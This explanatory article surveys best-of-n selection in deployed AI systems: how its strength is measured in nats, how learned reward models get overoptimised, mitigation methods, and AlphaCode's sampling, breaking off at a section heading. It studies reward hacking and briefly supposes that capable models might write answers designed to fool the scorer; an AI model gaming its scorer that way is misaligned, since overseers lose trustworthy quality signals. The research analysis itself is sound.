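# How much selection pressure deployed AI products apply at inference

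## What selection at inference is and how its strength is measured

Selection at inference means generating several candidate answers from a trained AI model and returning only one. Inference is the use of a model after it has been trained. A language model picks its words partly at random, so asking it the same question ten times usually yields ten different answers, some better than others. A developer with a way to identify the better answers can improve what users see without changing the model. Generating ten candidates takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one.

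The weak point of selection is the method used to tell good candidates from bad ones. Computers can rarely measure the quality of a text directly, so developers select using a proxy. A proxy that works well for choosing among four candidates may work badly for choosing among a million, which is why the strength of selection is worth measuring.

### Generating, scoring and choosing

The simplest form is best-of-n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it in three steps: draw n responses to a prompt independently from the model, score each one, and return the response with the highest score. Engineers also call this reranking or rejection sampling. The method is crude but competitive with more elaborate techniques. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports results for WebGPT, a research model that answered questions by browsing the web. Picking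 the best of 64 WebGPT answers beat a version that OpenAI had trained further by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). One reason may be that 64 attempts visited many more web pages. Even best-of-4 significantly improved human ratings.

The selector is whatever makes the choice, and some selectors are much more trustworthy than others. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong proof of the statement the user supplies, but that statement may not express what the user meant. A test suite runs a candidate program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its mistake. A vote (also called consensus or majority vote) returns the most common answer. It needs no outside knowledge of what is right, but it works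 only where a program can recognise two answers as the same. For essays, advice and other open-ended text, developers use a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict human preference or correctness, or have another language model act as judge.

Proof checkers and test suites usually pass or fail each candidate and do not rank the ones that pass. A reward model scores each candidate with a number, so there is always a top candidate, and the top score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows.

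### An explicit maximiser

Several well-known arguments for AI catastrophe start from a machine that maximises something. They conclude that such a machine, with a slightly wrong objective and enough ability, will push the world towards an extreme that nobody wanted. A common reply, which Turner (2022) defends in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that trained models do not maximise anything. In reinforcement learning, a training program assigns numerical rewards and adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more frequent. Turner argues that this adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin acquires habits of spotting rubbish and carrying it to the bin, but need not also acquire a desire for reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected animals for reproductive fitness but did not produce animals that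 pursue reproductive fitness as such. A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, a family of methods that adjust behaviour directly, without explicit planning.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reach a related view by measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". They had models attempt each question many times, at least 30 in most tests, and split the errors into a part that repeats across attempts (bias) and a part that varies (variance). The share of error due to variance grew with the length of the model's reasoning on science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. Errors that vary between attempts do not look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

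Both arguments concern the model, but best-of-n adds a step outside the model. The algorithm ends with an arg max, which selects the candidate with the highest score. A program that runs it therefore maximises the score over the n candidates, whatever happens inside the network. This means a developer can build a system that maximises a score by applying best-of-n to a model that maximises nothing.

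The same reward model could be used in training or at inference. In training, it shapes how the model tends to answer, and the trained model then answers in one attempt without using it. At inference, it ranks candidate answers to the user's question, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Alignment researchers sometimes call the training case amortised optimisation and the inference case direct optimisation. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts into one reduced the share of the error that varied between attempts. A system that pools many attempts is therefore more consistent than the model inside it, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes are repeated each time.

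Best-of-n selection brings back maximisation, but only over n outputs the model was already disposed to write, so for small n it restores less of the argument for catastrophe than one might think. An output must be among the n draws to be chosen, so selection can multiply its probability by at most n. If a model writes a disastrous plan once in a billion draws, best-of-4 returns it at most four times in a billion. The limit is much less reassuring with a million candidates. An output that appears once in a million draws then has a 63% chance of being in the pool, and if it is there, a selector that scores it highest will return it.

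A commenter on Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, argues that models strongly directed at "solving the task" could make reinforcement learning unsafe for reasons similar to the old ones. That may be right, but the claim is about what training produces, and it would apply equally to a system that samples one answer and returns it.

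### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, from economics, describes the trouble with maximising a stand-in. OpenAI quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose an employer hires whoever gets the highest mark on a standard test. With four applicants, the top mark probably belongs to one of the more capable. With ten thousand, the employer is selecting harder on the same test, and the top mark may well belong to someone who has seen the questions before.

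In machine learning, the mark corresponds to a proxy score, and the ability the employer wants corresponds to the true quality, or true reward. A Goodhart effect, or overoptimisation, occurs when stronger selection keeps raising the proxy score while true quality stalls or falls.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain the mechanism by comparing it to the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, but that estimate is usually too high, so the winner overpays. Similarly, the more candidates there are in best-of-n, the more likely it is that the proxy overrates the one with the top score.

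Overrating alone, however, does not make the output worse. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve, then half of the winner's lead over an average candidate is error and half is real, so quality keeps rising with n. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring candidates are worse, on average, than those scoring slightly lower. Huang and colleagues bound the quality lost relative to a good alternative policy by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because more draws make a good response more likely to appear. The second is the reward model's typical error multiplied by the square root of n, and it grows because more draws turn up rarer responses, where the score is least reliable. They also construct cases in which the loss does grow, but the bound describes the worst case, and a particular reward model may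 do much better.

Under somewhat idealised assumptions, including that every output has a unique score, Khalaf and colleagues prove that true quality can change direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak in the rise-then-fall case the hacking threshold. The theorem does not locate this peak for any real reward model, so finding it takes experiments like those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

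### Three formulas

Comparing a vote over 64 answers with a test suite that rejects nineteen programs in twenty requires a common unit. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions: p, the outputs that the model gives in a single draw, and q, the outputs that users receive after selection. For each output y, take the factor q(y)/p(y) by which selection has changed its probability, take the natural logarithm, and average over the outputs that the system returns:

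KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The result is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Zero nats means selection changed nothing. OpenAI describes the quantity as a measure of how much optimisation someone has done.

The pass/fail filter is the easiest case. Suppose that a share s of single draws pass, and that the system keeps drawing until one does. Failures vanish from the output, and every passing text becomes 1/s times as probable as before, because the passing texts must now add up to the whole. The factor is the same for all of them, so the average of its logarithm is simply

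KL = ln(1/s) = −ln(pass rate).

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove this for what they call rewind-and-repeat. The formula does not include the number of samples.

A vote over very many samples also acts as a filter, which passes only samples that give the most common answer. If that answer has a share m of single draws, a large enough vote returns it practically every time. Its probability rises from m to 1, so KL = −ln m. A 40% share gives 0.92 nats. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the most common answer has at least a quarter of the draws, so an unlimited vote applies at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Small votes produce a much smaller shift. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a vote of three returns the more common answer 64.8% of the time, a shift of only 0.005 nats, compared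 with 0.51 for an unlimited vote.

Best-of-n takes one more step. Replace each candidate's score by its rank u, the share of single draws that score lower. For one draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since a single draw has density 1 everywhere, n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection has changed the probability at u. The average of ln u for the winner works out at −1/n, and therefore

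KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation assumes that no two candidates ever tie. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound for language models, though many papers had treated it as exact. A model can write the same text twice, and the second copy gives the selector nothing new to choose from. In their simplest example, a model has two equally probable outputs. The true value for best-of-n then never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit as n increases.

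The formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. With n = 64 and δ at one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats, so the formula is close for long answers with many possible wordings. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", given to Google's small Gemma 9B model, it was already noticeably too high at about 20 samples.

The table gives, for a range of n, the bound, the pass rate at which a pass/fail filter would be equally strong, and the highest possible win rate, n/(n + 1). The win rate is how often the selected output outscores a fresh single draw.

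| Candidates (n) | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Equally strong filter passes | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1 in 1.9 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1 in 6.3 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1 in 24 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1 in 95 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 1 in 377 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 1 in 3,679 | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1 in 368,000 | 99.9999% |

The number of nats grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. Beyond the first few rows, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples, so it considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimisation. The win rate is based on the selector's own score, so even at 99.9%, a human reader might like the selected output less.

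### Why the number of samples is a poor guide

If a system draws a million programs, runs them against a test suite that 5% of them pass, and returns a random one that passed, the selection is −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, slightly less than best-of-64. Finding a program that passes takes 20 draws on average, and the remaining draws don't change what the user can expect to receive. If the system has a fixed budget of draws and returns a random candidate when nothing passes, the same filter gives 1.0 nats at 16 draws and 2.9 at 100, and barely more after that.

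A small number of attempts can understate the strength of selection. If one attempt in a million proves a theorem, a checked proof represents 13.8 nats of selection even when the first attempt succeeds.

How a system chooses among the survivors matters just as much. In the example with a million programs, about 50,000 pass the tests. If a reward model then picks the highest-scoring of those, this stage contributes up to 9.8 nats. The strengths of successive stages add up, which brings the total to the 12.8 in the last row of the table. Two systems with the same model, tests and sample count can therefore differ by a factor of four in selection pressure, and most of the pressure in the stronger one comes from selecting on a learned score.

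Developers publish sample counts more readily than pass rates. For systems that stop at the first success, Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate selection strength without knowing the pass rate. If the first pass comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the strength in nats. A first pass on attempt 20 gives 3.5 nats. A single estimate is noisy, so a precise figure requires averaging over many runs. Benchmark tables often report pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct and involves no selector.

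### What the formulas leave out

The three formulas cover a system that draws independent candidates from one model and returns one unaltered. Developers now use much of their inference computation in other ways. Huang and colleagues mention long chains of thought, models that rate or correct their own responses, and planning and search.

A longer chain of reasoning changes the distribution of answers, sometimes drastically, but no selector outside the chain compares finished candidates. One could in principle compute a KL divergence between a model's answers with short and long reasoning, but it would describe a change in the model's behaviour rather than the effect of taking an arg max over a proxy score. The model may well consider and discard alternatives within the chain, but the formulas do not measure that.

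In synthesis, a model reads several candidates and writes a new answer, which need not match any of them. Selecting one of n candidates multiplies an output's probability by at most n, but this limit doesn't apply to synthesis. A synthesis of eight drafts could be a light edit of the best one or something the model would almost never write unaided, so the number of drafts doesn't measure how much more likely synthesis made the output.

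Search over many rounds can be much stronger than its sample count suggests. In blockwise best-of-n, the system writes several versions of a stretch of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. The nats from each round add up, so ten rounds of best-of-4 produce forty pieces of text and up to 6.4 nats, whereas forty complete candidates in a single round give at most 2.7. Beirami and colleagues note that the blockwise method generally reaches a similar balance of reward and divergence with an n one-tenth as large. Evolutionary search goes further because it feeds earlier winners back to the model as examples, which shifts the distribution that the next candidates come from. After a few rounds, the only fixed baseline is a single draw from the original prompt.

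The measure also excludes selection during training. Meta's Llama 2, for example, was trained on answers chosen by best-of-n. A user who draws one answer from such a model benefits from that earlier selection, but at inference n = 1 and the divergence is zero.

Even where a formula applies, OpenAI cautions that "not all nats are equal". At small divergences, best-of-n improves output more per nat than reinforcement learning does. A figure of 3 nats measures how far selection has moved the output, but whether the move is an improvement depends on the selector, which could be a proof checker or an unreliable reward model.

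### Products, production systems and demonstrations

Sample counts also come from three settings with very different limits on money and time. A sold product is a service or paid tier that ordinary customers can use. The vendor pays for every candidate on every request, and customers wait while the system works, so both cost and waiting time limit n. A production system does routine work on real tasks inside an organisation, whether or not outsiders can buy access to it. It can spend hours on a problem if the result is valuable enough, but it still has to justify its running costs. A demonstration run is carried out for a contest, benchmark or research paper. Because the team needs the result only once, its budget for one problem can be thousands of times what anyone would spend on an ordinary request. WebGPT's best-of-64 was a demonstration run.

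The same model can be used in all of these settings with a different n in each. A developer may report a benchmark score obtained by sampling 10,000 candidates per problem, but sell subscribers a service that samples only one per reply. The benchmark then measures the model under 8.2 nats of selection, while a subscriber's ordinary reply involves none.

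## Learned scores: how many samples before quality falls

Reward models are the selectors most exposed to Goodhart effects, and the number of samples at which quality stops rising depends on the reward model. In published tests, some led to worse selections within a few hundred candidates, while another was still helping at 1,860.

### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to mark essays consistently out of ten, so developers train reward models on comparisons. A language model answers the same prompt twice, and a person picks the better answer. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number.

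The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. For maths, developers often train a variant called a verifier on solutions marked right or wrong, and its score estimates the chance that a solution is correct.

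Best-of-n uses this score to judge responses of a kind that was rare in its training data. The training pairs are ordinary samples, while the winner of a best-of-1,000 typically ranks in about the top thousandth of what the model writes. A training set of 90,000 pairs contains 180,000 responses, and only about 180 of them would rank that high, so the winner's score at large n is largely extrapolation.

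### A gold model in place of people

Finding where quality peaks requires judging the winning responses at many values of n, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. Instead of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, built for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and defined true quality as its score. They used this "gold model" to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

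A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the candidates. For each n, the team selected the candidate with the highest proxy score and looked up its gold score. The gold score first rose with n and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. One formula described the gold curves well:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the average gain in gold score over a single draw, and d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain erodes.

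Because it is easy to find a formula that fits existing data, Gao and colleagues chose theirs using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They report that the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores, but they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

By the formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), or (α/2β)² nats. β fell smoothly as proxies grew, so larger proxies peaked later and higher. More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement, but training on four times as many comparisons gave a large one. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the candidates, selection improved quality less than it did with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but the gold score peaked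 at almost the same number of nats.

### A worked example

The peak is sensitive to β, as an invented example shows. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 candidates, and the gain is 1.25. For a worse proxy with the same α but β = 0.4, the peak is at 1.56 nats, or about 12 candidates, and the gain is 0.63. Doubling β halves the best achievable gain and, in this example, cuts the best n by a factor of more than a hundred.

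The worse proxy's gain falls back to zero at 6.25 nats, where the better proxy's gain peaks. Under the formula, a proxy's gain always returns to zero at four times the nats of its peak, and beyond that point selection is worse than a single draw.

The curve is also fairly flat near the top. With the better proxy, 12 candidates give 0.94, or three quarters of the maximum. A developer who doesn't know which of the two proxies they have can therefore lose a quarter of the possible gain by stopping at 12, but all of it by going to 1,400. If real scorers behave at all like this, there is a good case for small n even when cost doesn't matter.

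### Why the curve turns

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and hence most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which the responses selected at large n differ so much from the training responses that the learned pattern no longer applies to them. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the proxy would score longer answers higher, and selection would keep favouring length well after it stopped helping. OpenAI's researchers had seen very long answers of this kind in other InstructGPT experiments. Independent, normally distributed error in the score cannot explain the fall, because it only reduces the gain from selection, an effect that alignment researchers call regressional Goodhart.

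One of their examples illustrates the averages with a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge". From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the winner was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. At n = 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's.

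The gold model makes errors, but the experiment treats its scores as true quality. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels but not the gap between those labels and what people want.

In their experiments, reinforcement learning against the same proxy also used far more nats than best-of-n before answer quality fell. A threshold of 6 nats for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to how far training can safely move a model.

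### Scorers on tasks with an answer key

For maths problems, an answer key can replace the gold model. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., OpenAI, 2021) trained a verifier to pick among solutions to school maths problems. Accuracy improved up to a few hundred samples, or around 5 nats, and then fell. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used a verifier that judged each step of a solution, and accuracy was still improving at 1,860 samples, or 6.5 nats. Checking each step may let through fewer solutions that only look right, although the underlying models had also improved by then. WebGPT's best-of-64 applies 3.2 nats, well below both figures.

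Huang and colleagues compared four publicly available reward models by having each choose the best of 8,192 answers (8.0 nats) written by Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model. On GSM8K, the school maths set from Cobbe's paper, the smallest reward model, OASST (1.4 billion parameters), left accuracy 5.6% below that of a single draw. The larger ones raised accuracy by 4.1% (2 billion parameters), 12.1% (3 billion) and 13.1% (7 billion). Size is evidently only part of what makes a reward model robust, since on MATH, a harder set, the 3-billion model raised accuracy by 41.7% and the 7-billion model by 21.7%.

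These figures compare 8,192 samples (about 8 nats) with one, so a scorer with a positive result may still have passed its peak. A rough guess is that OASST's accuracy on GSM8K peaked at about 19 samples or fewer. This assumes that accuracy follows the formula of Gao and colleagues, in which a scorer that is below the single-draw level at 8 nats must have peaked at 2 nats or less. They fitted the formula to reward-model scores, and accuracy may behave differently.

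OASST also did badly in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which used it to select among answers from Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512 (5.2 nats). On MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the harder MATH set, it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, which is far worse than picking at random among the model's answers.

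### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but could not describe the effect with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the developer has M comparisons. The average gain from K nats of selection is then at most

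σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first quantity inside the minimum limits selection even with a perfect scorer, and the second limits what the scorer can learn from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the scorer has no information about any others, so it cannot reliably find anything better than the best of the responses compared. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further selection can't raise this limit.

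With 300,000 comparisons, if one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the limit is about 6.4 nats, or best-of-1,600. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented and would be hard to measure for a real system, so the limit's rate of growth is more informative. Ten times as much data raises the limit by 2.3 nats, which corresponds to roughly ten times as many candidates. The best construction in the paper achieves about half that increase in nats, so the useful n should grow in proportion to something between the square root of the amount of data and the amount itself.

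The experiment follows the earlier gold-model design with newer models. The gold model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. For the test, it generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts.

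For each proxy, the team took the best average gain at any n up to 8,192 and plotted it against M. A straight line in √(ln M) fitted well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A straight line in ln M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two forms was better for that proxy. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the √(ln M) line fitted better than the ln M line by a statistically significant margin. Adding realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, weakened the fit only slightly.

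In either form, the benefit of more data grows slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so making large n safe by collecting more preferences will take a great many of them.

### Is best-of-n the right way to select?

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection method could do with an imperfect scorer. Their answer depends on coverage, which describes how readily the model already produces the responses one wants. To define it, take some better policy π* as a target and let π be the model being sampled:

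C = average of π*(y)/π(y), over responses y drawn from π*

Suppose 5% of a model's samples are correct, and the target policy returns only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the model. Each correct answer is then 20 times as likely under the target as under the model, so C = 20. If ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's samples, no method can guarantee a loss relative to the target much smaller than √C · ε, however much computation it uses.

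Best-of-n generally fails to reach this limit. Even with the best choice of n, its guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Ignoring C and other constants, an error of 0.01 gives a loss of about 0.05, where 0.01 is possible. This happens because n controls both the chance of finding a good response and the risk of picking an overrated one. In the bound, a scorer with a tenth of the error allows only about 4.6 times as many candidates.

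The shortfall mostly disappears when answers are either right or wrong. Every correct answer then needs the same boost (20 in the example), and a well-chosen n comes close to the theoretical limit. The team's experiments used tasks of this kind, which they suspect is why their more elaborate method often had no clear advantage.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favorably. They object to ε because it is based on squared error, which changes enormously if every score is multiplied by ten, even though best-of-n still returns the same response. They also doubt that a numerical true reward means much when people only compare two responses. Instead, they measure a scorer by how often it disagrees with the true preference between two ordinary responses, and the output by its true win rate, the chance that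 it is really better than a fresh draw. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the earlier method can be arbitrarily worse.

Block is an author of both papers, and their results do not formally contradict each other because they use different measures. Win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so a selector that is slightly better in 99 comparisons and disastrous in the hundredth scores 99%. That may be a fair summary for the tone of a chat reply, but it is a poor guide where rare disasters matter most, and there the older measure seems preferable. Both papers find that too large an n can still lead to reward hacking, and their favourable conclusions assume a well-chosen n.

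### When quality must fall

Khalaf and colleagues describe reward hacking as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but their conditions are narrower than that word suggests. They depend on how true quality varies with the proxy score. As the number of samples, n, grows, the selected output's proxy score moves towards the maximum. A large enough n must therefore eventually reduce quality if quality falls near the maximum score, but very large n does no harm if quality rises there. By their criterion, quality rises and then falls with n when it increases with the score among the lowest-scoring outputs and decreases among the highest-scoring ones.

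Their claim that quality changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward needs a further condition. Suppose the ranking, from bottom to top, consists of 50% bad answers, 40% good, 9.9% bad and 0.1% good. The chance of returning a good answer rises from 40% with a single draw to 61% with best-of-3, falls to 5% with best-of-45, and rises again to 99% with best-of-5,000, so quality changes direction twice.

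The claim holds if quality has only one peak or trough along the ranking, which may well be common. A developer who hasn't checked this cannot conclude from a fall in quality at n = 45 that it will stay low at larger n, and learns little about n = 45 from seeing quality rise up to n = 3.

### Pessimism and hedging

The easiest correction is to stop at the right n. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure, HedgeTune, to find it. A developer collects a sample of responses with both proxy scores and trusted scores. The trusted scores might come from people or from a model too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to ranks and calculates the n at which the expected trusted score stops improving. This calibration is done once, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the trusted scores.

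They also test soft best-of-n, which chooses each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with very large λ it becomes ordinary best-of-n. In one test they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy accurate everywhere except among the top-scoring 5%, where higher scores meant worse answers. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The problem appears at such a small n because, with 50 draws, the highest-scoring candidate comes from that top 5% in 92% of cases.

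Huang and colleagues propose a different algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism. It calculates a cutoff score from the candidates, rejects responses below it, and accepts those above it with a probability that grows in proportion to how far they exceed it. A separate setting, β (unrelated to the β in the formula for R), limits how much more likely the procedure can make any response. In best-of-n that limit is n, so it rises with every extra draw, but in InferenceTimePessimism it stays fixed, and drawing more candidates cannot push quality below a guaranteed level.

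With the weak OASST scorer on GSM8K, the method turned the 5.6% loss at n = 8,192 into a gain of 0.9%. With the 7-billion-parameter scorer it gained 12.4%, against 13.1% for plain best-of-n. The method therefore improves results a lot when the scorer is bad, but slightly reduces the gain when the scorer is good.

Yu and colleagues consider that approach too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses, including unusually good ones. Their method, called caution, adjusts each response's score separately. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal activations. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably atypical, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the error. With this method, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512.

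On BIG-Bench Hard, the same combination fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Selecting on the penalty alone did much better, peaking at 22.9% and scoring 22.1% at n = 512. Choosing the most typical response therefore worked better than choosing the highest-scoring one, even though the small network was trained only on school maths. A penalty can't make up for a reward model that provides so little useful information about the task.

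Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises selection only when it makes a response more than M times as likely as in a single draw, where M is a chosen limit. They prove that its win rate stays optimal and does not decay as n grows. As with the other methods, the developer must choose a setting, and choosing well takes some knowledge of how wrong the scorer is.

### The thresholds side by side

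The table converts each sample count with the best-of-n formula, so the nats are upper bounds.

| Study | Scorer | n | Nats | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Reward model trained on human preferences | 64 | 3.2 | Beat a version trained further by reinforcement learning |
| Cobbe and colleagues | Verifier for whole solutions | Some hundreds | About 5 | Accuracy got worse beyond this |
| Yu and colleagues | OASST, on GSM8K | 512 | 5.2 | 71.5%, down from a peak of 79.3% |
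| Lightman and colleagues | Verifier for each step | 1,860 | 6.5 | Still improving |
| Huang and colleagues | OASST (1.4 billion), on GSM8K | 8,192 | 8.0 | 5.6% below a single draw |
| Huang and colleagues | 7-billion scorer, on GSM8K | 8,192 | 8.0 | 13.1% above a single draw |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion, against a 70-billion gold model | Up to 8,192 | 8.0 | Best gain grew with √(ln M) |
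| Gao and colleagues | 3 million to 3 billion, against a 6-billion gold model | Up to 60,000 | 10.0 | Rose, then fell; larger proxies peaked later |

No single number of nats separates safe from harmful selection. On the same problems, with the same model writing the answers, selection at 8 nats left accuracy below that of a single draw with one scorer and raised it substantially with another. The rise and fall seen in the gold-model experiments also appears with real answer keys and newer models, so the pattern probably carries over to current systems, although the positions of the peaks probably don't.

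The largest proxies in the gold-model studies have 3 and 4 billion parameters, and a developer today can afford to train a much larger scorer on many more comparisons. The studies' trends suggest that quality would then peak at a larger number of samples, though extending them that far is guesswork.

However, quality could peak at fewer samples when people judge it than when a gold model does. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may resemble one another, so a proxy and a gold model can share mistakes. If both overrate long answers, padding raises the measured quality even though a human reader would see no improvement. Aouad and colleagues may have reduced this problem by using a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies, though both kinds of model learn from broadly similar text.

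The models that write the candidates have changed as well. Gao and colleagues assumed that theirs were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and cautioned that their formulas might break down for models that could. A more capable model might routinely write answers designed to fool the scorer. Selection could then pick one even with a small n, because such answers would no longer be rare.

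## Programming contests: from a million samples to a thousand

Programming contests are useful for studying selection because an outside judge grades the result. Contestants submit programs to a server, which runs them on hidden tests. The problem statement usually contains only one or two example tests, and contests cap or penalise wrong submissions, so a system that writes thousands of programs must choose a handful to submit without knowing which are correct.

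All the contest runs in this section were demonstrations. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of programs per problem in the best-known runs fell from a million to about a thousand.

### AlphaCode

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a system that DeepMind built for contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. AlphaCode sampled up to a million programs for each problem. To vary them, the team requested half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. The system then ran every program on the example tests and discarded the roughly 99% that failed.

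Thousands of programs often remained, many of them the same solution written differently. The team trained a second model to write new test inputs. The correct outputs for these inputs were unknown, but the team could still cluster programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. The final settings used 50 inputs and at most 8,192 programs. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each of the ten largest clusters, starting with the largest. This amounts to a vote on behaviour, and Li and colleagues suggest that it works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

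The table gives the share of problems that the largest model, with 41 billion parameters, solved within ten submissions. The team tuned the system on the validation problems and kept the test problems separate.

| Programs drawn per problem | Validation, filter only | Validation, filter and clusters | Test, filter and clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
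| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% | – |

Each tenfold increase in samples added between two and nine percentage points to the solve rate. On the validation problems, clustering 100,000 programs did as well as filtering a million without clustering. When the system skipped the filter and submitted ten programs at random, generating more programs to pick from made no difference.

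On the validation problems that the largest model could solve, an average of 1.47% of its programs passed the example tests, which is 4.2 nats by the filter formula. Across all validation problems, the average was 0.73%, or 4.9 nats. Pass rates varied greatly between problems, and the logarithm gives more weight to the hard ones, so the average strength of the filter was higher than these figures.

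The clustering stage selects more strongly when the clusters are smaller. If each of the ten largest held 4% of the surviving programs (an invented figure), taking one program from each would add 0.9 nats of selection pressure.

Finally, the hidden tests pick out a correct program from up to ten submissions, which can add at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. In simulations of ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average and needed 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit of ten, it ranked in the top 48.8% but needed 28.8 submissions per solved problem. In one run, it made 345 wrong submissions on one of the easiest problems before a correct one, because the selection stages had ranked the wrong programs higher.

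Li and colleagues assumed that 7,500 of Google's AI chips would run for the full duration of each simulated contest. They note that raising the solve rate quickly becomes impractical, because each further gain takes exponentially more samples.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

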